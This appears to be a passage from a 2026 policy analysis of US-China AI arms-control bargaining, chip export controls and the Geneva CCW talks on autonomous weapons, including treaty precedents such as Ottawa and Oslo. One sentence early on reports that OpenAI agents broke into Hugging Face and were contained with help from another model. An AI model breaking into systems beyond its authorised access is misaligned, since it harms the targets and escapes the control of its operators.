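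Bessent described the agreement in two ways, first saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". The narrower version would permit a drone to choose and attack a truck, because one such strike is not a major action. An officer who approves targets from a list every few seconds could satisfy even the broader version.

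This pattern is what one would expect from the bargaining example. The two governments wrote down measures that demand little of either and leave the American lead unchanged. The more demanding promise is unwritten and vaguely worded, so each government can decide what it has promised. The talks may still be useful. According to an essay from Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, rivalry may overshadow them, but a Chinese open-source model reportedly helped to contain the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July. A channel for such incidents benefits both countries, whichever is ahead.

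### Chip controls and the case against arms control

The United States can also try to keep its lead without China's consent. It restricts sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. In November 2026 the best chip China could buy under licence was Nvidia's H200, and Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened the rules, including those on chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent.

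In the bargaining example, chip controls are an attempt to raise the leader's chance of winning. They don't require inspectors in China, although officials still have to catch smugglers. But according to Asia Times, the consensus in China is that tighter controls will push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. The controls also have little effect on small drones, which don't need advanced chips.

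Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, make the full case for denying China technology instead of negotiating with it. They disclose that Anthropic's Claude model largely wrote the section on the state of AI in their article, which they wrote for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American security think tank. They argue that China favours arms control because it is behind in models and hardware and so benefits if everyone slows down, and because it intends to cheat, while American courts would make American companies comply.

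They consider verification almost impossible, since the same model can draft a legal brief or a phishing campaign. They also cite the Soviet Union's poor record of compliance and Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles, which other governments knew about but failed to punish. They conclude that the United States should restrict its adversaries' access to chips, cloud computing, software and skilled people, and move as fast as it can.

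Egel and Vaynman answered several such arguments five years earlier in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* (2021). They point out that arms control can preserve an advantage, because a weaker state may prefer an unequal agreement to the alternative. If both sides comply, a freeze keeps the leader ahead. Dodge and Hochberg's claim that a slowdown favours China therefore depends heavily on their claim that China would cheat.

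Egel and Vaynman also show that cheating doesn't always ruin arms control. The Soviet Union built a radar at Krasnoyarsk that violated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, but the two superpowers still concluded the INF Treaty and continued to negotiate START. The United States could also respond to violations by withdrawing, as it did from the INF and Open Skies treaties. These precedents are less reassuring for drone software, because an army can change software much faster than it can build a radar.

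Dodge and Hochberg also underestimate what inspectors could do about hardware. They maintain that nobody can inspect or cap computing time, yet their own policy requires governments to trace chips and control cloud access to them. They admit that enforcement is weak, and cite a case in which Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that allegedly contained restricted Nvidia chips. But if governments can trace chips well enough to deny them, they can probably also verify compliance with a cap on large computing clusters.

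They cite a half-life of five to ten years for the West's control over key inputs to AI, which raises a further problem for their recommendation to race ahead. If the half-life is five years, only a quarter of the American advantage would remain after ten. The leader could use that time to extend its lead, or to obtain favourable terms before its advantage fades. Racing is the better choice only if the leader can keep renewing its advantage.

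Their objections apply more strongly to military software than to large computing clusters, and do not show why two rivals should avoid a channel for reporting accidents.

### What states without advanced AI want

Many developing countries worry more about being left out of AI than about losing an AI race. In July 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese-drafted resolution, with more than 140 co-sponsors, on helping these countries develop their own AI capacity. In July 2026, governments met in Geneva for the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, co-chaired by ambassadors from El Salvador and Estonia (Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). Later that month, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly from the developing world, according to Asia Times.

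Countries with few advanced weapons to give up still have markets and votes, and an agreement would have less authority without them. China can win their support by offering technology. Dodge and Hochberg see China's proposed World AI Cooperation Organization as an attempt to set the rules and spread technology to its allies. But these countries would want access to the technology even without China, and a treaty that contained only prohibitions would not provide it.

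Open-weight models complicate an exchange like the one in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A government won't promise restraint in return for a model it can download for free. It might promise restraint in return for computing power, training, or help against armed groups' drones. Mali and Burkina Faso, for example, could gain more from controls on smuggled drone parts than they would lose from a limit on weapons they don't have.

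### Ways to make a deal possible

**Unequal limits** are the most direct remedy if the states agree on who is ahead. In the original example, a division of 60 to 40 makes both better off than a race. But a published ratio can humiliate the weaker state, and it becomes outdated as that state grows stronger, though the parties could revise it every few years. They could instead set an equal cap at the leader's present level, which lets the rival catch up but not overtake. A leader would accept this only if it expected the rival to catch up anyway.

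**Trades across weapons** can help even when the two states disagree about their strength. In the example where no deal remained, the leader wanted 0.55 and the rival 0.50, a total of 1.05. If each state gave up something that mattered little to it but more to the other, and each gained 0.03 overall, there would be 1.06 to divide and a deal would become possible. Egel and Vaynman propose making American missile defences negotiable in return for limits on other countries' weapons.

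In an AI agreement, China might limit its exports of attack drones in return for access to more advanced chips. Harding (2026) of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, would probably object, having warned in *Xi Comes to Washington* against agreements that give up lasting American advantages. The value of drones is also hard to compare with that of chips. Weisiger adds that governments may demand concessions in unrelated disputes in return for arms control, and may avoid seeming eager in case others demand more from them.

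**Phased duties** reduce what each side risks at any one time. Suppose the leader has to give up 0.20 in total, in four steps of 0.05, and the rival has to complete a matching step each time. If the rival reneges at the first step, the leader has lost only 0.05. The order of the steps is often the hardest question. In 1946 the United States offered to give up its nuclear weapons once international control was in place. The Soviet Union wanted the weapons destroyed first, and the talks failed.

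A grace period can also help states with fewer resources. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, gave developing countries ten extra years to comply. Ten years would be far too long for AI, because a rival three months behind could overtake the leader during a much shorter grace period.

**Thresholds for entry into force** protect a state from being bound before its rivals are. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect after the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and any 40 other states had ratified it. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty requires ratification by 44 named states, so any one of them can block it. If each had an independent 98 percent chance of ratifying, the chance that all 44 would do so is only about 41 percent. An agreement on AI could require ratification by the United States, China and a modest number of other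 states, as long as it names every country whose absence would make the rest withdraw.

**Incentives for non-parties** matter because a state outside the agreement can keep developing what the members have given up. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's Technical Governance Team has proposed halting the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Countries that joined could use the members' supervised computing clusters for beneficial purposes, and richer members would share the costs of monitoring. Countries that stayed out would lose access to advanced chips and could face import bans on their AI services. In extreme cases, members could sabotage prohibited projects.

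The plan relies on a narrow supply chain. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the leading AI processors. A coalition that included the United States, China and their main suppliers could therefore put great pressure on every other country. It would have little power over a member as large as China or the United States, and an attack on a nuclear-armed state's data centres could start the war the agreement is meant to prevent.

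## How the negotiating forum shapes the outcome

Unequal limits, phased duties and trades across weapons are useful only if governments have a forum in which to negotiate them. For autonomous weapons, that forum has been the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) since 2013. Its 128 parties include the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel, so rules agreed there could cover most major militaries. But the parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

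If all 128 parties voted under a two-thirds rule, a text would need 86 votes, and its supporters could ignore the 42 most reluctant governments. Under the consensus rule, they have to satisfy even the most reluctant one. How much that government can demand depends on what happens if the talks fail. The expert group's mandate ended in 2026, so its work would have stopped without a new decision. States that wanted a treaty had more to lose than Russia did if the work stopped.

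### From "discuss" to "formulate"

In 2013 the parties asked for an informal meeting of experts "to discuss" autonomous weapons. Digital Watch records one such meeting each year from 2014 to 2016, before the parties set up the Group of Governmental Experts. In 2023 they told the group to "consider and formulate" parts of a possible instrument, which all of them would have to accept, and left open what kind of instrument it would be. The speaker in a briefing published as the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* called this "a carefully crafted formula". It let the group draft parts of a future text while states still disagreed about whether to negotiate one and whether it would bind them.

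The CCW has sometimes moved faster. Its parties adopted a protocol on blinding lasers in 1995, the last new one to ban a type of weapon, and a protocol on explosive remnants of war in 2003. The Guardian's statement that the CCW had passed no new weapons law in 30 years, reported in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), is therefore a little harsh.

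Support for a treaty grew quickly in 2026. WILPF counted just over 40 states in favour of negotiating on the basis of the rolling text when the March session began, and more than 70 when it ended, after a group of African states joined. On 22 October a coalition of 50 states, including France, Germany, Italy and Brazil but not Britain, asked the coming review conference for a strict negotiating mandate, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026).

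The main proposals differed on what the group should write and how fast. The details come from 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report based on the adopted final document and the working papers.

| Proposal or decision | What the group would write | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 4 November | A non-binding text | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
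| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama, 13 November | A new protocol | Draft by the 2027 meeting of parties | 25 in 2027 |
| Proposal in the conference papers | A new protocol | Draft by the 2028 meeting | 15 a year |
| Decision adopted | An "instrument" of undecided legal status | Report to the 2028 meeting | 10 a year |

The United States argued that states could revise a non-binding text as technology and military practice changed, and could apply it without waiting for ratification. It also said nobody had shown that autonomous weapons needed new legal limits. The seven states replied that the remaining disagreements should be negotiated rather than discussed further. The adopted timetable gives the group 20 days over two years, fewer than the seven states wanted for 2027 alone.

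### The Seventh Review Conference

The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, and Russia blocked its agenda the same day in a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). The parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, and they worked on the mandate behind closed doors. The most detailed public account of how the mandate changed is Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). Løvold wants a treaty, but his account of the successive drafts is specific.

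| When | What the group would do | What it would produce |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate | A legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" | A "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate | A "framework protocol" to codify existing law and add rules "where appropriate" |
| Friday night | Negotiate | A protocol, then a partly binding instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", then one without that presumption |
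| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus" | An instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus" | An instrument |

The alternative that appeared on Thursday, "consider and formulate", was the wording of the 2023 mandate, so the group would have continued roughly as it had for three years. Nobody seemed to know what a "framework protocol" was, since the CCW is already a framework to which states attach protocols.

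According to a rumor among delegates, the head of the Russian delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. If this was true, no draft containing the word "negotiate" could have passed, and the majority's concessions on "protocol" gained it nothing from Russia, though they may have helped with the United States.

It is also hard to establish how much each objector contributed, because the final document does not name the states that objected. Løvold reports that Russia refused the last draft that contained the word "negotiate". *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) quotes a Swiss news report that the United States was among the opponents of a mandate for a binding ban. According to Jurist, Russia raised procedural objections, repeated its view that existing law is enough, and cited its own earlier paper, which argued that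 the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Because one objection is enough to block a mandate, Russia's refusal meant that the United States did not have to show whether it would have done so alone.

Neither of the two substituted words rules out a treaty. In 2019 the UN General Assembly, on a Russian proposal, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, which produced a binding treaty. The CCW's 2003 protocol also came from a mandate to negotiate an "instrument". Dropping "prohibitions and restrictions" may matter more, because those words would have committed the group to writing both tiers of the two-tier approach. Without them, Russia and the United States can argue in 2027 that a restatement of existing law fulfils the mandate.

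### What the new mandate requires

According to 日本時事新聞, the final document requires the group to write an instrument setting out which principles and requirements of humanitarian law apply to autonomous weapons and how states should implement them. The group will consider how existing law applies, which measures would help states comply, and whether the law needs codifying or developing. Its report must recommend a legal form for the instrument, including whether states should adopt it as a binding protocol. In 2027, the group meets on 1–5 March and from 30 August to 3 September, and its chair briefs the parties in November.

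The parties also endorsed the elements the group had adopted in September, which gives the group an agreed but limited starting point. The ICRC told the conference that the experts had reaffirmed general principles of humanitarian law without agreeing on the content of any prohibition or restriction. The final text omitted a ban on autonomous weapons whose behaviour nobody can predict, despite broad support for one.

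A binding protocol would need consensus twice more. A single objection can keep it out of the expert group's recommendations or stop the parties from adopting it at the 2028 meeting. Twenty states would then have to ratify it before it took effect. The laser protocol took about 33 months from adoption to entry into force. At that pace, a protocol adopted in November 2028 would take effect in late summer 2031, and only for the states that had joined it. As of May 2026, 111 of the 128 CCW parties had joined the laser protocol.

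Switzerland's ambassador Julien Thöni chaired the conference, and its foreign ministry called the result a significant step forward and proof that progress is still possible despite geopolitical tensions (Corriere del Ticino, *Conferenza sui robot killer, per il DFAE è «Un passo avanti significativo»*, 2026). The ministry admitted that most of the work lies ahead and that the consensus rule had prevented the binding mandate most states wanted. Negotiators told NPR that the agreement was better than nothing (*Killer robots*, 2026).

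ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" but thought the size of the majority sent a strong signal. Stop Killer Robots called the outcome disappointing and the lowest common denominator. Its director, Nicole van Rooijen, said armies are already using this technology, so delay puts civilians at risk.

The Swiss description is fair compared with 2023, because the group now has to write a whole instrument in two years instead of three. The campaigners are right that this doesn't protect them any better against a veto. Russia and the United States can take part in every session until 2028 and then decline to recommend a protocol, with no greater consequences than they faced in November.

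### The count of 98 states

The most commonly quoted figure for the size of the majority comes from Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, published at the midpoint of the conference. The figure is the campaign's tally of government statements, not a vote count. According to Jurist, it includes states "supporting or open to" a binding instrument, which is a looser test than the campaign's headline suggests. The Swiss press reported it as nearly 100 countries in favour of negotiating a ban.

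A campaign has an interest in reporting a high number, but an invented one would be easy to expose. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) had counted more than 70 states that were ready to negotiate, 66 of them CCW parties, and the ICRC also reported more than 70. If all 98 states had been CCW parties and had voted yes, they would have made up 77 percent of the membership, enough for a two-thirds majority. If only the 66 had voted yes, they would have fallen 20 votes short. A majority for a treaty is very likely, but the count does not show that any particular text would win two-thirds of the vote.

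### Votes in the General Assembly

All 193 UN members can vote in the General Assembly, including those outside the CCW, and no state has a veto there. In December 2025, the Assembly voted 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions, for a resolution calling on CCW parties to complete the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". Another resolution that month, on military AI more broadly, passed by 167 to 5, with 5 abstentions. The United States voted against both under President Trump, after voting for the corresponding resolutions in 2024 under President Biden.

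On 29 October 2026 the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament and includes every member state, voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, for a stronger text calling on CCW parties to move on to negotiations. Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against it, and China abstained. The sponsors lost almost no support, although this text asked for much more than the earlier one.

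Such votes show what governments will endorse without committing themselves to anything, since the resolutions are not binding. Three weeks later, any one of the five opponents could block what the 163 had supported. Resolutions can still be useful, because the Assembly can start a treaty even though it can't impose one. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a conference that worked by consensus. Its supporters took the finished text to the Assembly, which adopted it five days later by 154 votes to 3. China abstained, then joined the treaty in 2020.

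The Assembly also convened the conference that produced the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined. One reason for the difference may be that the great powers helped negotiate the Arms Trade Treaty and obtained many of the changes they wanted, while the nuclear-armed states stayed away from the talks on the nuclear ban.

### REAIM and the American declaration

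Governments can also write a text that each state is free to sign or not. The Netherlands and South Korea began a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in 2023. Unlike the CCW talks, the summits cover targeting software and other military AI as well as autonomous weapons, and companies and researchers attend alongside governments.

At the first summit, in The Hague, about 60 states, including the United States and China, endorsed a short call to action. About 60 states, including the United States but not China, endorsed a more detailed "blueprint" in Seoul in September 2024. In February 2026, at A Coruña in Spain, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed a list of 20 principles on matters such as human responsibility, clear chains of command, testing and training. The signatories included Britain, Canada, France, Germany, the Netherlands, South Korea and Ukraine,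 but not the United States or China.

The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, compared the governments' position to a prisoner's dilemma, because each wants responsible limits but fears that its adversaries will not observe them. Even so, the principles are voluntary and contain little beyond what a careful army would do anyway. Discouragingly, support fell by almost half when the text became more concrete. The change of government in Washington explains the American absence, but not why some two dozen other countries did not sign.

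The United States has its own opt-in text, the political declaration of 2023. Fifty-eight states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but China, Russia and India had not. The declaration set up working groups where officials from the endorsing states could compare how they test and oversee military AI. Those exchanges can continue without a treaty, but endorsements mostly from American allies and partners do little to reassure those countries' rivals.

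### What Ottawa and Oslo achieved

Twice before, states that failed to get a ban in the CCW wrote one elsewhere. In May 1996 CCW parties tightened their rules on landmines without banning them. That October Canada invited governments to return to Ottawa within 14 months to sign a complete ban, and 122 of them did so in December 1997. A decade later Norway started a similar process on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, and 107 states adopted the resulting ban in Dublin in May 2008.

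Both processes let only committed states shape the result. Participants in the Ottawa process settled the text at a conference in Oslo, where they could adopt it by a two-thirds vote. The United States took part and asked for exceptions, including one for Korea, but it could not block the treaty and left without signing. The Dublin conference adopted rules that also allowed a two-thirds vote if participants failed to agree (Diplomatic Conference for the Adoption of a Convention on Cluster Munitions, *Final Document*, 2008, annex).

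Britain, France, Germany and Japan joined both treaties. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel joined neither.

Countries that stayed out of the treaties still changed their behaviour in some ways. More than 50 countries once made antipersonnel mines, and *Landmine Monitor*, a yearly survey by campaigners, now lists only about a dozen that still make them or reserve the right to. Open trade in them has nearly stopped. The United States has barely used mines since the 1991 Gulf War, and in 2014 it renounced their use outside Korea. Textron, the last American maker of cluster munitions, ended production in 2016, citing both the political climate and weak orders.

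The treaties were not the only cause of restraint. The United States had stopped exporting antipersonnel mines in 1992, five years before the Ottawa treaty. Its restraint was also easy to undo. President Trump lifted the limits on mines in 2020. President Biden restored them in 2022, but sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and antipersonnel mines in 2024. Russia has used both weapons heavily in Ukraine. Stigma seems to have restrained companies, exporters and armies that did not badly need the weapons, but it had much less effect on armies fighting a large war.

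The separate treaties also changed what states would accept in the CCW. In 2011 the United States, Russia and China backed a protocol that would have banned only cluster munitions made before 1980. About 50 states objected that it would give legal approval to newer ones, and they were able to block it because the CCW decides by consensus, a rule that usually protects the great powers.

Then members began to leave. Lithuania withdrew from the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the Mine Ban Treaty that December, followed by Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. Ukraine said in July 2025 that it was suspending the Mine Ban Treaty. The treaty has no provision for suspension, and a state at war cannot complete a withdrawal until the war ends. The five states that left the Mine Ban Treaty are a small share of its 166 members, and no state had left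 in its first 26 years. But all five border Russia, and they left when mines regained military value for them.

### Whether such a treaty would help now

Løvold concludes that states serious about protecting people from autonomous weapons will have to act outside the CCW. No state could then veto the treaty, so it could include the two bans the ICRC wants, on unpredictable weapons and on weapons aimed at people. Members could refuse to make such weapons, sell their components or let allies store the weapons on their territory. The treaty could be agreed well before 2031, since the Ottawa process took 14 months, while the CCW has taken 13 years to move from a mandate to "discuss" to one to "elaborate". Other states could join later.

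The opponents' resistance also suggests that such a treaty would have some influence. A CCW protocol binds only the states that join it, so Russia and the United States could have let others negotiate one and stayed out. They may have resisted because they expected it to affect them anyway, through allies, suppliers and public opinion. India had already warned that rules could stigmatise the technology.

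Japan's government disagreed in a 2024 submission to the UN, arguing that rules are effective only if every state concerned takes part, including those with advanced technology. 日本時事新聞 concludes that a protocol without the main powers would bind Japan while leaving its neighbours' weapons unregulated. Russia, North Korea and the United States voted against the October resolution. Ukraine would be unlikely to give up the ability to let its drones find Russian vehicles, and the five countries that have just left the Mine Ban Treaty have similar fears.

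Campaigners would also find it harder to stigmatize autonomous weapons than mines. Photographs of people who had stepped on mines drove the Ottawa campaign, but a victim's injuries don't show whether a weapon was autonomous, and a company could sell the same drone to treaty members and non-members.

As with an unverified ban, these objections are weaker for autonomous weapons aimed at people than for drones that target vehicles. A treaty limited to weapons aimed at people would not cover the drones now changing the war in Ukraine, but more states could join early and stay in when their security worsened.

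States do not have to choose between the two routes yet. They could use the 2027 and 2028 sessions to write the strongest text the great powers will discuss. If one state then blocks it, they could take it to the General Assembly, as the supporters of the Arms Trade Treaty did. The prospect of that vote would give Russia and the United States a reason to bargain over the text, because a veto would no longer be certain to stop it. But the majority could spend two years making concessions to governments that do not intend to join, and then adopt a text too weak to be worth having without them.
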